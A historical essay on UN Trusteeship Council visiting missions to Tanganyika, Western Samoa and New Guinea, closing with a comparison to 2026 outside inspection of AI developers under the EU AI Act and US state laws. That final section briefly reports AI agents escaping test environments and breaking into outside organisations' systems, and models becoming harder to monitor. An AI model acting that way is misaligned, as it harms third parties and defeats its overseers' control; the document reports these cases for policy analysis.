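Britain's written observations had at least 193 numbered paragraphs. Jaipal answered the main criticisms on 8 March, a few hours before Reid spoke, according to the UN Trusteeship Council's *Official Records* (1955).

Britain's most sweeping complaint was that the mission had got its facts wrong. Lennox-Boyd read Parliament a passage from the observations about an "accumulated substructure of error" that left the recommendations without any claim to authority. One alleged error was the statement that non-Africans had received the best-watered and most fertile land. Jaipal pointed out that the 1951 mission had also found that most of this land was of good quality and in areas with good rainfall.

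Other alleged errors concerned the Meru, a people who had lost land to European settlers. Jaipal said the mission had taken its facts from district commissioners and a 1947 government commission report. He conceded that officials and others had given the mission some inaccurate details, but said these had not influenced its major recommendations. He defended the mission's honesty more convincingly than its fact-checking. Still, a mistake about the history of a farm in Meru country had little bearing on whether Tanganyika could train a civil service by 1979.

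Lennox-Boyd also complained that the report gave TANU's views "disproportionate emphasis" and paid too little attention to chiefs and councils, though he admitted that he did not know how the mission had divided its time. Jaipal replied that the mission had recorded all the views people expressed to it, and that nobody could blame it for leaving out people it had not met. But a mission had some choice about whom to meet. Eirene White, a Labour MP who sympathised with TANU, told Parliament that, as far as she knew, the party had no organisation in wide areas of the territory.

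But the government was itself making it harder for TANU to organise. In late October 1954, about six weeks after the mission left, the governor ordered officials to seize the assets of a provincial branch that the registrar of societies had refused to register. According to Hansard, only six of the party's 30 branches were registered by the following April. John Hynd, another Labour MP, had heard that officials of the branch were accused of making "near-seditious" speeches. He asked why the government had punished the whole branch, but Lennox-Boyd would not give details. The number of TANU's branches was therefore a poor guide to how many Africans agreed with it.

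Britain also warned that the report would damage investment and stability. Its special representative, Grattan-Bellew, told the UN Trusteeship Council that people in the territory had accepted the existing policy for about three years and the Council had twice endorsed it. He said a sudden change would upset economic progress and disrupt social services. Jaipal granted that very rapid political change might frighten off foreign capital, but he did not think investors should regulate how fast Africans advanced politically. He argued that a declared goal would win the nationalists' co-operation and make the government's task easier.

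He also suggested borrowing from the World Bank to develop the territory's resources. Grattan-Bellew replied that the bank usually charged more than the market rate. Both men were predicting how investors would behave, and neither estimated the likely loss. White, who did not oppose African self-government, also criticized the mission, because he thought it had underestimated how much outside money Tanganyika would need.

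Jaipal asked whether Britain could accept a tentative timetable and revise it with experience, as paragraph 431 allowed. Grattan-Bellew thought that the stages would be arbitrary and that a timetable, once fixed, was very hard to change. He thought people would be frustrated if the territory missed an early date and discouraged if the government chose a distant one for safety. Jaipal answered that Britain had voted for a much shorter fixed period of trusteeship in Somaliland.

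White raised a different objection, telling Parliament that a target date might hold Tanganyika back if it was ready sooner. This objection was stronger than most of Britain's because it would apply even if everyone acted in good faith. A revision clause might not solve the problem if the governing state alone could decide when to use it.

Finally, Britain complained that the mission had not consulted local officials about the date. Jaipal said the mission had raised it with the governor, who thought it better to discuss it in London. There the Colonial Secretary told Eguizabal that Britain opposed the principle of a timetable, and left no room for further discussion. If Jaipal's account is accurate, the mission had tried to consult the people who mattered most. It could still have asked district officers how quickly they could train African successors, and their answers would have made the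 estimate easier to defend.

### Publication before Britain's reply

By the mid-1950s an administering authority usually received a mission's report two to four weeks before the press did, but its written reply could come later.

The UN released the Tanganyika report in New York on 24 January 1955. Grattan-Bellew complained that it had reached the press in Tanganyika before Britain could study it and reply. The territory's Legislative Council unanimously passed a resolution expressing deep regret at the Trusteeship Council's procedure. According to the UN Trusteeship Council's *Official Records*, Sir Charles Phillips, who led the unofficial members, also complained that a summary had appeared in Tanganyika before any unofficial member, or most of the official ones, had seen the report itself.

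Lennox-Boyd strongly disliked the report, but he told Parliament that the Council had "scrupulously" followed its normal procedure. The complaint was therefore about the procedure itself, and his delegates at the UN were already asking other Council members to consider a different one. Reid wanted the Council to reconsider its practice of publishing reports before it had studied them.

A longer delay would have let Britain correct some factual mistakes before newspapers repeated them, and people in Tanganyika would have read its reply alongside the criticism. But if the UN had waited for the reply, an administering authority could have postponed publication by replying slowly. A fixed delay avoided that, though it had to be long enough for officials to read the report.

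Jaipal suspected that the early publicity had also affected Britain's reply. He accused Tanganyika's European newspapers of distorting the report and creating alarm. He told the UN Trusteeship Council that two paragraphs of the British observations closely resembled the newspapers' criticisms, though perhaps only by coincidence. He did not show that officials had copied the newspapers, and both may simply have had the same fears.

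Few people could read the report for themselves. In March the House of Commons library had two copies, and Britain was arranging free copies for leaders of opinion in Tanganyika. In May an MP was still complaining that only a very limited number of duplicated copies existed. The United Nations (1955) printed the report, Britain's observations and the Council's resolution together in a 136-page volume. Readers could then compare the criticism with the reply, but the public argument in Tanganyika had begun months earlier with a newspaper summary.

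### Sears and his instructions

On 25 February 1955 Sears told the Council that, as a member of the mission, he viewed the timetable somewhat differently from his government. The United States saw merit in target dates for territories close to self-government but considered a timetable too rigid for Tanganyika. It thought that progress was hard to estimate and that self-government might sometimes come sooner than a target date. On 8 March Sears went further and said his delegation did not believe setting a date would speed up Tanganyika's development in any way.

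An internal American document from that April, *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for International Organization Affairs (Key)*, shows how this happened. Key wrote that Sears had endorsed the timetable in an individual capacity. Britain and Belgium had flatly rejected it and protested strongly to the State Department, which instructed Sears to tell the Council that his government did not consider a timetable realistic or practical for either territory at that time.

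According to Key, Sears wanted to make friends with Africans even if this irritated America's European allies. The department shared that goal but didn't want to alienate the allies, and Key admitted that doing both was difficult.

The United States also had its own interests, because it governed the Pacific Islands. Its positions on trusteeship were compromises between the State, Defense and Interior departments. In April 1955 Sears told an Interior official that it was ridiculous to assume other Council members would apply timetables to the Pacific Islands if he advocated timetables, which suggests that someone in Washington was worried they would.

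The rule that mission members answered only to the Council had protected Sears in writing the report, but in the Council chamber he spoke for the United States. The Council preferred to send its own sitting representatives on missions, so a government could make an inspector argue against his own recommendation a month after its release.

### Two witnesses from Tanganyika

The UN Trusteeship Council heard two very different accounts of African opinion that March. Phillips spoke for the unofficial members of Tanganyika's Legislative Council, whom the governor had appointed. He said that only about 20,000 of the territory's people were truly indigenous and that everyone else was an immigrant from Asia, Europe or another part of Africa. He also said it was too early to tell how long the inhabitants would need before they could choose their form of government.

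The Haitian delegate, Dorsinville, thought it dangerous to treat people as immigrants because their remote ancestors had come from elsewhere. He later added that if dates of arrival mattered, Africans would still have a better claim than Europeans or Asians. India, Syria, El Salvador and the Soviet Union doubted that Phillips's organisation represented the territory. Their doubts were reasonable, though TANU had not won an election either.

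The United Nations' *Index to Proceedings of the Trusteeship Council* (1955) records that Julius Nyerere, TANU's president, appeared before the Council on 7 March. By Dorsinville's account, he accepted equal representation for a transitional period and asked that Africans then have a majority in public bodies. He wanted Britain to say what it meant by "independence". He protested strongly against continued immigration and the transfer of land to settlers, because both could strengthen European control before Africans had any.

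Both sides used Nyerere's moderation to support their arguments. Dorsinville cited it as evidence that Africans' demands were reasonable. Reid cited Nyerere's remarks as proof that the races already worked well together, and praised African leaders such as Nyerere for recognising the need for foreign investment. On parity, Nyerere had asked for change after a reasonable period, whereas the mission had proposed three years.

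The trip gave him a larger audience at home. He reported on it to a very large open-air meeting in Dar es Salaam, the capital, and the *Tanganyika Standard*, a local newspaper, praised his balanced views. But he gave up his job as a schoolmaster because the heads of his mission school considered his politics incompatible with it. White told Parliament that he had gone to New York with his headmaster's permission. She had also heard that the government might withhold its grant towards his salary while he was away, which she said would be "really shabby" if true.

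White did not accuse the government of forcing him out, and she had some sympathy with the school. But an African teacher who spoke publicly to the UN had something to lose. The same mission had met this problem in Ruanda-Urundi, where it summarised some petitions without naming the petitioners. Ryckmans told the UN Trusteeship Council that leaving out the names had confirmed the petitioners' fears of reprisals, given people the impression that the mission shared those fears, and broken the Council's rules on anonymous petitions. Printing the names might have avoided that impression, but if the fears were justified, only the petitioners would have suffered.

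### What the Council decided in 1955 and 1956

On 10 March 1955 the Council asked Australia, Belgium, China and Haiti to draft its conclusions on Tanganyika. The Council's members were deeply divided over parity. Syria wanted representation of the population as a whole after a short transition, and China asked Britain to consider an African majority on the unofficial side after three years. Belgium thought parity had to last for a considerable period to keep the territory stable. The Soviet Union rejected any division of seats by race.

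According to Hansard (1955), Lennox-Boyd told Parliament on 4 May that the Council had not endorsed the mission's major political recommendations, in particular the timetable.

Washington's instructions to Sears may have mattered a good deal. The Council was evenly divided, so a timetable would have passed seven to five if the United States had voted with all six non-administering members. Those six might not have agreed on a text, but American opposition made it very unlikely that any text would pass.

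A year later the United States helped revive part of the idea. Sears was then the Council's President, so Benjamin Gerig spoke for the American delegation. Gerig, who had drafted Key's memorandum about Sears the previous spring, asked Britain and Belgium to consider whether they could set target dates for intermediate steps in political, economic, social and educational development. Sears wrote in *Letter From the Representative at the Trusteeship Council (Sears)* that the proposal was very limited. Britain, for example, might add three or more Africans to the Legislative Council after three years. The dates could change along the way.

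According to Sears, the British representative opposed this "almost angrily". Sears expected Britain to protest again in Washington and wanted his superiors to know that he had followed their instructions. On 2 April 1956 the Council approved reports on Tanganyika and Ruanda-Urundi that recommended intermediate target dates, although Britain and Belgium opposed them.

Unlike the mission's original proposal, the new formula did not require anyone to predict Tanganyika's condition in the 1970s. It also gave later missions something to check. They could count the African members of a legislature at the end of three years, but could hardly say whether the territory was on schedule for 1979. But a recommendation from the Council did not oblige Britain to set any dates.

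Nyerere continued to appear before the Council. At a hearing on the annual report for 1955, he sat beside Marealle II, paramount chief of the Chagga people, and welcomed not being alone, according to the UN Trusteeship Council. Lennox-Boyd had accused the mission of listening to TANU and neglecting educated chiefs, but at this hearing a prominent chief put his case to the UN alongside TANU's president.

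### Was the forecast right?

Counted from 1954, the majority's estimate put self-government between 1974 and 1979. Tanganyika became independent in December 1961, a little over seven years after the mission left. Earlier that year Nyerere, as prime minister, had sat at the table while the UN Trusteeship Council discussed the territory's future.

The mission's opponents were even less accurate than its majority, whose estimate was off by at least twelve years. Grattan-Bellew had told the Council that the country and its people would not be ready in 20 to 25 years. The French representative had thought self-government was perhaps a quarter of a century away, even on an optimistic view.

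The accuracy of the forecast also depends on what the majority was trying to predict. Britain's representative had said that self-government required a large body of educated people who could run the territory, and developed resources. Tanganyika had not met the first condition by 1961, even on a generous reading. According to a contemporary account published by South African History Online, about 500 pupils a year gained a School Certificate, the main secondary qualification. Fewer than half of the children received any formal schooling, and there was one doctor for every 16,776 people.

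The mission may therefore have been roughly right about how long it would take to train enough people, but wrong to assume that independence would come only after that. Britain and the nationalists agreed to independence without most of the preparation that Britain had called essential in 1955, so the early date did not prove that Tanganyika had developed three times as fast as the mission expected.

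There is no good evidence that the report brought Tanganyika's independence forward. It gave TANU's demands international attention, and Nyerere's hearing raised his standing. But in the following years TANU built a mass following and did well in the elections of 1958 and 1959, Ghana became independent in 1957, and British ministers became much more willing to leave Africa. Kenya and Uganda, which were never trust territories and received no visiting missions, became independent within about two years of Tanganyika. Trusteeship may help explain why Tanganyika was first of the three, but its smaller settler population and unusually strong nationalist party may also help explain it.

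A British Royal Commission on East Africa also called for change in its 1955 report. Sears wrote in *Memorandum From the Representative at the Trusteeship Council (Sears)* that its recommendations went much further than the mission's and were more "revolutionary in their pro-African approach". His comparison needs some caution, because he was defending his own record and the commission was mainly concerned with land and economic development. But if he was even partly right, Britain was hearing demands for reform from its own advisers as well as from the UN.

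Somaliland offers a limited test of the argument over fixed dates. The General Assembly had set a ten-year trusteeship there, due to end in December 1960, but the territory became independent in July, five months early. This suggests that a fixed date could still be moved, despite Grattan-Bellew's warning about unalterable timetables. But the change was small. If Britain had accepted 1979 as Tanganyika's date, Nyerere would have had to persuade it to move the date by about 18 years.

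## The missions to Western Samoa in 1947 and 1959 and to New Guinea in 1962

Britain had not asked for the timetable that the 1954 mission proposed for Tanganyika, and rejected it. New Zealand asked the Trusteeship Council to send a mission to Western Samoa in 1947, and announced reforms very similar to the mission's proposals before the mission had finished its report. Australia's response to the 1962 mission to New Guinea fell in between. It refused to be hurried into creating a parliament, but within two years it created one that was smaller than the mission wanted. What each government already intended to do explains more of the difference than the quality of the advice does, though some missions may have given better advice than others.

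### The petition from Western Samoa

On 28 October 1946 New Zealand sent the UN its draft trusteeship agreement for Western Samoa. It showed the draft to Samoan leaders two days later, and they resented that the UN had received it first. One of them said that foreign powers had divided Samoa in 1899 and passed the western part to New Zealand in 1919 without the people's consent, and that the same thing was happening again. At the leaders' request the Administrator, who governed the territory for New Zealand, called a fono, a council of representatives from every district. The representatives talked for four days with no New Zealand official present and then gave the Administrator a petition.

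More than a hundred leaders signed the petition, which the United Nations (1947) printed in the mission's report. They asked for self-government, for New Zealand to act as "Protector and Adviser" as Britain did in Tonga, and for a meeting with the people of American-ruled Eastern Samoa about the division of the islands. The Administrator and an envoy from the prime minister spent three days arguing that the draft agreement was consistent with these aims, but the Samoans would not accept it. The General Assembly approved the agreement anyway that December.

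New Zealand forwarded the petition to the UN in January 1947. When the Council took it up in April, Sir Carl Berendsen, New Zealand's representative, asked for an on-site inquiry, and the other members all agreed. He had already told a committee of the Assembly that nobody should be surprised if a proud and intelligent people wanted to govern themselves. New Zealand was therefore publicly sympathetic to the petitioners before any inspector left New York, although it had not promised them anything.

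Francis Sayre of the United States chaired the mission. The other members were Pierre Ryckmans of Belgium and Eduardo Cruz-Coke, a Chilean senator who replaced Awni Khalidy of Iraq when Khalidy could not go. Cruz-Coke arrived five days late and left almost three weeks early, so Sayre and Ryckmans were the only members present for nearly half the visit.

Sayre's team was based in Western Samoa from 4 July to 28 August 1947, apart from a short trip to see how Tonga was governed. Eight weeks was generous for a territory of about 72,000 people. The team spent ten days touring the outlying districts by car, boat and canoe and on foot.

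The extra time helped the mission examine whether support for the petition was as unanimous as it appeared. At public meetings in every district except Falealili, orators said that all Samoans supported it. Local leaders in Falealili wanted a period of education before self-government, even though the district's three representatives had signed the petition. The mission learned that Samoan leaders customarily presented a collective decision as unanimous, and that people who disagreed kept quiet at the time but might oppose it later.

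In private, some Samoans and many Europeans said that a large proportion of the people, perhaps a majority, did not want immediate self-government. The mission gave less weight to these Samoans' views because many of them had ties to the administration. Its members never agreed on how many dissenters there were, but they agreed that the dissent was only about timing, which was probably the most that three visitors could establish without a secret ballot.

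### Two plans in the same few weeks

The mission did not think Samoans could yet run a modern government without outside help. Very few Samoans had any secondary education, and they had held only minor posts in the administration. But the mission thought New Zealand would run a greater risk by giving them too little power than by giving them too much, and wrote that "too parsimonious a measuring out of self-government would be worse than nothing."

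The Samoan leaders gave the mission their own plan in July. It put the three Fautua, the territory's highest-ranking chiefs, at the head of the state. On 27 August Walter Nash, New Zealand's acting prime minister, announced his government's plan in Parliament. The mission left Samoa the next day and adopted its final report in New York on 12 September.

| Question | Samoan leaders, 25 July | New Zealand, 27 August | Mission, 12 September |
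|---|---|---|---|
| Head of government | The three Fautua | A Council of State: the Administrator and the Fautua | A Council of State: a High Commissioner and the Fautua |
| Legislature | 41 Samoans and three or four Europeans | 14 Samoans, five Europeans, six officials and the Administrator | An absolute majority of Samoans, with some Europeans and officials |
| Who presides over it | Not specified | The Administrator | One of its own members |
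| New Zealand's veto | Limited, with an appeal to the UN | Kept in reserve | Kept, with each use reported to the UN |
| Hiring of officials | A board choosing local people on merit | An independent authority in Samoa | A commission in Samoa |

The mission expressed "very great satisfaction" that New Zealand's plan was so close to its own. The resemblance is less surprising because the two sides had been talking throughout. New Zealand was already considering reforms when the mission arrived, and kept it informed of them. Two senior officials from Wellington stayed in Apia, the capital, for most of the visit, while New Zealand held its own talks with the Samoan leaders. The mission informally told both New Zealand and the Samoans how its thinking was developing.

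It had a practical reason for this. The Council would not consider the report until November, and the mission did not expect the General Assembly to act before late 1948, too late for New Zealand to legislate that year. Until then, the Samoans would have found it hard to accept an offer from New Zealand, because the UN might recommend something better. If they kept refusing, reform might stall for two years.

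The mission was sensible to share its views early, and doing so probably brought the Samoans reform sooner. But it also makes the similarity between the mission's plan and New Zealand's almost useless as evidence of who influenced whom. Either may have taken ideas from the other, or both could have taken them from the Samoan leaders, who had proposed the Fautua's leading role a month before Nash spoke. Another possible source was J. W. Davidson, a Cambridge lecturer who had recently made a thorough study of Samoa and whom the mission consulted in Wellington.

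In an interview reported in the *Press*'s *Western Samoa* (1947), Sayre said that New Zealand had done much for Samoa, but that fundamental changes were needed and its government was itself convinced of this. In the General Assembly the following year, India's delegate praised New Zealand for carrying out many of the mission's recommendations. Poland's delegate took a bleak view of the trust territories as a whole but considered Western Samoa one of the few exceptions.

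New Zealand had learned that resisting Samoan demands could make Samoa hard to govern, because a protest movement called the Mau had practically paralysed its administration from 1926 to 1936 by refusing to co-operate. Concern for its international standing was another motive for responding to the Samoans, according to the Ministry for Culture and Heritage's *UN mission arrives in Samoa, 1947*. UN supervision may therefore have made New Zealand more willing to reform before any inspector arrived, and comparing the two plans would not reveal that influence.

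### A mission to prepare for the end of trusteeship

In 1958, New Zealand asked for another inspection of Western Samoa. A regular mission was due to tour all the Pacific territories the next year, but New Zealand wanted a separate one with special terms of reference. It told the Council, in a memorandum that the United Nations summarised, that such a mission could examine everything that would matter in ending the trusteeship agreement and find out at first hand what the Samoans wanted. New Zealand also hoped to suggest ways to reach the aims of trusteeship as early as possible.

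New Zealand wanted a wider mandate because it could not end the trusteeship by itself. It needed the agreement of the General Assembly, where many members distrusted colonial governments' accounts of their own territories. A report by a mission that had spoken to the Samoans would carry more weight there than New Zealand's word. An ordinary mission would have had to visit three other territories as well, and nobody would have asked it whether Western Samoa was ready for independence.

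In October 1958 the Council told the new mission to examine, in consultation with New Zealand, how far the territory had attained the objectives of trusteeship and what further steps it needed to take. It gave no such instruction to the other 1959 mission, which went to Nauru, New Guinea and the Pacific Islands.

Arthur Lall of India chaired the 1959 mission to Western Samoa. The other members were Omar Loutfi of the United Arab Republic, Jacques Kosciusko-Morizet of France and Sir Andrew Cohen of the United Kingdom. India and the United Arab Republic criticized colonial rule, so their approval would have been worth having. Samoans voted for independence in a UN plebiscite in 1961 and became independent on 1 January 1962.

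A similar subject had caused much trouble in Tanganyika, but this time the administering authority, New Zealand, had asked for the inquiry and planned to bring its own proposals. A government that helps choose the question can steer inspectors towards the answer it wants. But New Zealand was trying to give up power, so the main risk was that it would leave too early or without settling how Samoans wished to be governed.

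### Sir Hugh Foot's mission to New Guinea

The 1962 mission to New Guinea was part of the ordinary three-year cycle and was not prompted by a petition or an invitation like New Zealand's. Sir Hugh Foot of the United Kingdom, a former colonial governor, chaired it. The other members were Carlos Salamanca of Bolivia, A. B. Bhadkamkar of India and Delmas Nucker, who had administered the Pacific Islands for the United States. They reached the territory on 8 April and spent 36 days there. Foot told the Council that they had stayed two months, but the whole trip lasted 49 days.

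Australia governed New Guinea together with Papua, its own colony next door. The two had shared a Legislative Council since 1951, which Australia enlarged in 1961. According to the United Nations, Australia's representative told a UN committee that the enlarged council had 37 members, of whom 12 were indigenous, and only six of those 12 were elected. When the council opened in April 1961, the government said it was ready to set target dates for social, economic and educational progress. It said political progress would depend on the people's response, and the next step could wait about five years.

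In *The Papua-New Guinea Elections 1964*, Bettison, Hughes and van der Veur list the main requests people made to Foot's mission: more schools, better prices for their crops, higher posts in the public service, stronger local councils and equality with Australians. A national parliament was not among them, but the mission proposed one, arguing that the territory's scattered peoples needed a central body to represent public opinion and help create it.

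The 1962 mission to New Guinea wanted a legislature of about a hundred members, elected directly by all adults in single-member constituencies. Voters could choose a candidate by a symbol, so they would not need to read. The mission proposed keeping perhaps five official members and abolishing the nominated seats and the separate seats for expatriates. It asked Australia to finish preparing for the elections by the end of 1963. It also called for a World Bank survey of the economy and for university education, with a hundred New Guineans chosen for higher study.

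Paul Hasluck, Australia's Minister for Territories, promptly rejected an immediate decision on electoral reform. He thought constitutional change should come through the Legislative Council, and that the mission wanted Australia to draw up and impose plans. The *South Pacific Post*, a local newspaper, called the proposals for a parliament and a university too idealistic to take seriously. In 1961 it had warned that moving too fast could repeat what happened in the Congo, which had fallen into civil war soon after Belgium's hurried departure. Foot stood by his proposals and himself warned of another Congo.

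Australia's answer in New York was more conciliatory. McCarthy, its special representative, told the UN Trusteeship Council's *1194th meeting* (1962) on 10 July that his government had not had time to consider the proposal for a parliament, and he would not commit the government to a date. But he said that Australia had anticipated many of the mission's suggestions and gave several examples.

| Proposal in 1962 | What Australia had already done | Position in early 1965 |
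|---|---|---|
| A parliament of about 100 members elected by all adults | Announced a future common electoral roll; set up committees to study the next steps | A House of Assembly with 64 members, 54 of them elected |
| A World Bank economic survey | Approached the Bank, whose staff had visited twice | Survey finished and published |
| A university, and 100 students for higher education | Received a committee's advice to open a university college by 1966 | A further official report on higher education, but no university yet |

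The World Bank survey is poor evidence of the mission's influence, because Australia and the Bank were already discussing it. The mission may have sped it up or kept Canberra from reconsidering it, but showing that would require evidence from the correspondence. The evidence on higher education is mostly weak too, because a committee had recommended a university college in 1961, and in 1965 people were still asking the next mission for a university at once. But McCarthy said that Hasluck had been interested in the mission's ideas on higher education and had ordered an annual quota of candidates, with money to encourage them to continue their studies. This is a small but fairly clear sign of influence, since Australia itself linked the order to the mission's proposals.

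### Who brought the House of Assembly forward?

The parliament is the most interesting case because Australia had not planned to create one so soon. Under the 1961 plan, the election due in early 1964 would only have renewed the Legislative Council, and a further advance would have been discussed afterwards. Instead, the election produced the House of Assembly, which first met in June.

The new House fell short of what Foot's mission had asked for. It had ten official members, where the mission had suggested about five. Another ten seats were open only to non-indigenous candidates. Its laws needed the Administrator's assent or, in some cases, the Governor-General's. W. J. Bloomfield, an elected member, complained in 1965 that the ten officials had complete control over financial matters.

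The United Nations' *Report on New Guinea* (1965), by the next visiting mission, described the House as following from one of the 1962 mission's chief recommendations. The House did come after the recommendation, but one UN mission was hardly a neutral judge of another's influence. The local Legislative Council had also begun to act before Foot arrived. About a month earlier, in March 1962, Lloyd Hurrell, one of its elected members, persuaded it to set up a Select Committee on Political Development.

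Indonesia was meanwhile pressing its claim to the Dutch-run western half of the island, which it took over the following year. This may have made Australia keener to show that its own half was advancing. Bettison and colleagues doubt that people in the territory took any interest in the elected council the Dutch had set up across the border, but the Australian government had wider concerns.

The same book nevertheless credits Foot's arrival with ending the chance of an unhurried review by the local committee. Earlier missions had mostly offered Australia general advice, which it could dismiss as the work of people who did not understand New Guinea. Foot's views were harder to dismiss because his reputation gave them weight with informed Australians and Australia's allies. The book also acknowledges disagreement over how much his report changed. A reasonable guess is that the mission affected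 the timing of the parliament more than whether it was created.

### Better advice or a more willing host?

The report by Sayre's mission arguably got a better welcome than the Tanganyika mission's because it was the better report. Sayre's mission had more time per inhabitant than any of the others, an anthropologist on its staff, and detailed plans from both the Samoans and the European residents. The Tanganyika mission had less time for a much larger country, and one of its members conceded some inaccuracies, so a government might reasonably have less confidence in its report.

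New Guinea does not fit this explanation well. Foot's mission had 36 days to cover a territory of about 1.5 million people who spoke hundreds of languages. It proposed a parliament elected by all adults within two years, whereas the Tanganyika mission had been prepared to keep racial parity for three years. The New Guinea proposal seemed riskier, yet Australia carried out much of it, while Britain refused the milder Tanganyika proposal. But Australia was under pressure that Britain had not faced in 1954. Eight years of decolonisation separated the two reports, and by 1962 the Council was telling missions to pay special attention to the General Assembly's declaration on granting independence to colonies.

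The welcomed report's forecast was not much more accurate than the rejected one's. Sayre's mission thought Western Samoa was too small and too poor in resources to become fully independent in the foreseeable future, but the territory became independent a little over 14 years later. Nobody could have known this in 1947, so the mistake does not explain New Zealand's response, but it is a reason not to treat a warm reception as proof of good judgement.

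Comparing recommendations within a single report is more informative, because the team and the length of its visit stay the same. In 1955 Britain was comfortable with the Tanganyika mission's advice on land and the civil service but not on political power. In 1962 Australia readily accepted the recommendation for a World Bank survey, which it was already discussing, and resisted the one for a parliament, which it had planned to leave for later. Both governments agreed most easily to what they already meant to do. The comparison is imperfect, since a mission may be better at judging schools than constitutions.

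Ryckmans's conduct suggests the same thing. In 1947 he endorsed a detailed constitution for Western Samoa. His mission had already told New Zealand what it was thinking, before the Council saw the report. In 1955, speaking for Belgium, he objected that the East African mission had prejudged the Council's conclusions. He could have defended the difference by saying that the Council had specifically asked the Samoan mission about self-government and had given the later mission no such instruction. But the cases also differed in that New Zealand had wanted the mission's advice, while Belgium did not.

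The two explanations are also hard to separate because a willing host can improve the advice. New Zealand's officials explained their plans to the mission and heard its ideas, so its report was likely to be practical and unlikely to surprise them. Britain would not discuss a timetable with the Tanganyika mission, which weakened the mission's estimate. A host can therefore make a report worse by refusing to co-operate, then reject it because it is poor.

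Separating the effect of a report's quality from the effect of the government's willingness would require cases in which good advice went to an unwilling government or bad advice to a willing one. People with no stake in the territory would also have to judge each report's quality without knowing how the government had replied. Quality mattered if better reports had more of their advice accepted even by reluctant governments, but much less if willing governments accepted weak and strong advice alike.

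To measure the missions' influence, a historian would need dated drafts from inside the governments. A New Zealand draft from June 1947 that already contained a Council of State and a Samoan majority would mean that Sayre's mission added little to the main design. If those features first appeared in August, after the informal talks, the mission or the Samoan leaders would deserve more credit. For New Guinea, the Select Committee's minutes and Hasluck's correspondence from the second half of 1962 might show whether anyone changed a date or a number of seats because of Foot.

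## How outsiders inspect AI developers in 2026

Britain had promised by treaty to let visiting missions into Tanganyika. Most outsiders who test advanced AI models have no such promise and can begin only if the developer agrees. The European Commission, however, has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand documents and model access from AI developers and to fine those that refuse. Up to late November, its reported uses of these powers were all requests for information.

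### The European Commission's right to demand access

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Under Article 91, the Commission may request the documents that developers have to keep and any other information it needs to check that they are obeying the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, to test a model directly when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when the Office wants to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole.

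The AI Office has to consult a board of national representatives before an evaluation, but it does not need the developer's consent. When the Commission requests access, it must state its reasons, a deadline and the fine for not complying. The Commission sets the date itself, whereas the administering authority had to agree to the date of each visiting mission.

Developers' duties under the Act began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. A 2026 law called the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses but left Article 92 unchanged. Detailed rules for evaluations followed on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

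The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By 1 September the Commission had written to more than 30 companies, mostly about safety and copyright, AFP reported in *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). These letters were a preliminary step that might lead to a formal investigation.

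The most serious inquiry concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. In July both companies disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. An OpenAI agent, a model that can carry out a series of actions on its own, escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

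According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission later asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. So far the Commission has worked much as the League's Permanent Mandates Commission did, by sending questions and reading the answers, although it has much stronger powers in reserve.

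### State laws that rely on the developer's own reports

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report, but neither requires an audit or gives officials a right to enter a company. Both cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and reserve their heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using outsiders to assess that risk. A developer could presumably comply with an approach that gives outsiders very little to do. But the state can fine a developer that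 breaks its own framework, so a promise of outside testing is binding as long as it remains in the framework.

The amended New York act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's law closely, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the act. The office might use that power to ask for closer checks, although the act doesn't mention them. The federal government may also challenge both laws, because President Trump has ordered agencies to contest state AI laws that hinder a lighter national standard.

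Neither state clearly requires a report of an incident like the Hugging Face hack. Losing control of a model counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's break-in to another company's systems that hurt nobody might count only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe, and had done so outside a test designed to provoke deception.

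| Arrangement | Reporting | Outside testing or audit | Entry to premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | On the Commission's request | The Commission may test the model | No express right |
| California SB 53 | Required | Developer describes its own approach | No right |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Required | Developer describes its own approach | No right |
| Testing agreements | As agreed | As agreed | As agreed |

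### Testing by agreement

Britain founded what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023 but gave it no legal power to make companies hand over models, so it needs developers' permission to test them. Its American counterpart signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that provided for access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed that body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and it continued working with both companies.

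Developers have reasons to agree to government testing. Government testers may know things about weapons and cyberattacks that a company doesn't, and a developer can mention the tests when it releases a model. But a developer that disliked the results could offer less time or an older version next time, and the testers could do little except complain. In 2026 Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, according to Agence Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, pointed out that from August the Commission could require access.

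A developer's consent matters less when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It did not need DeepSeek's permission because it could download the weights. CAISI could test the finished models, but it could not see how DeepSeek had trained them or what the company was still working on.

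### Who does the inspecting

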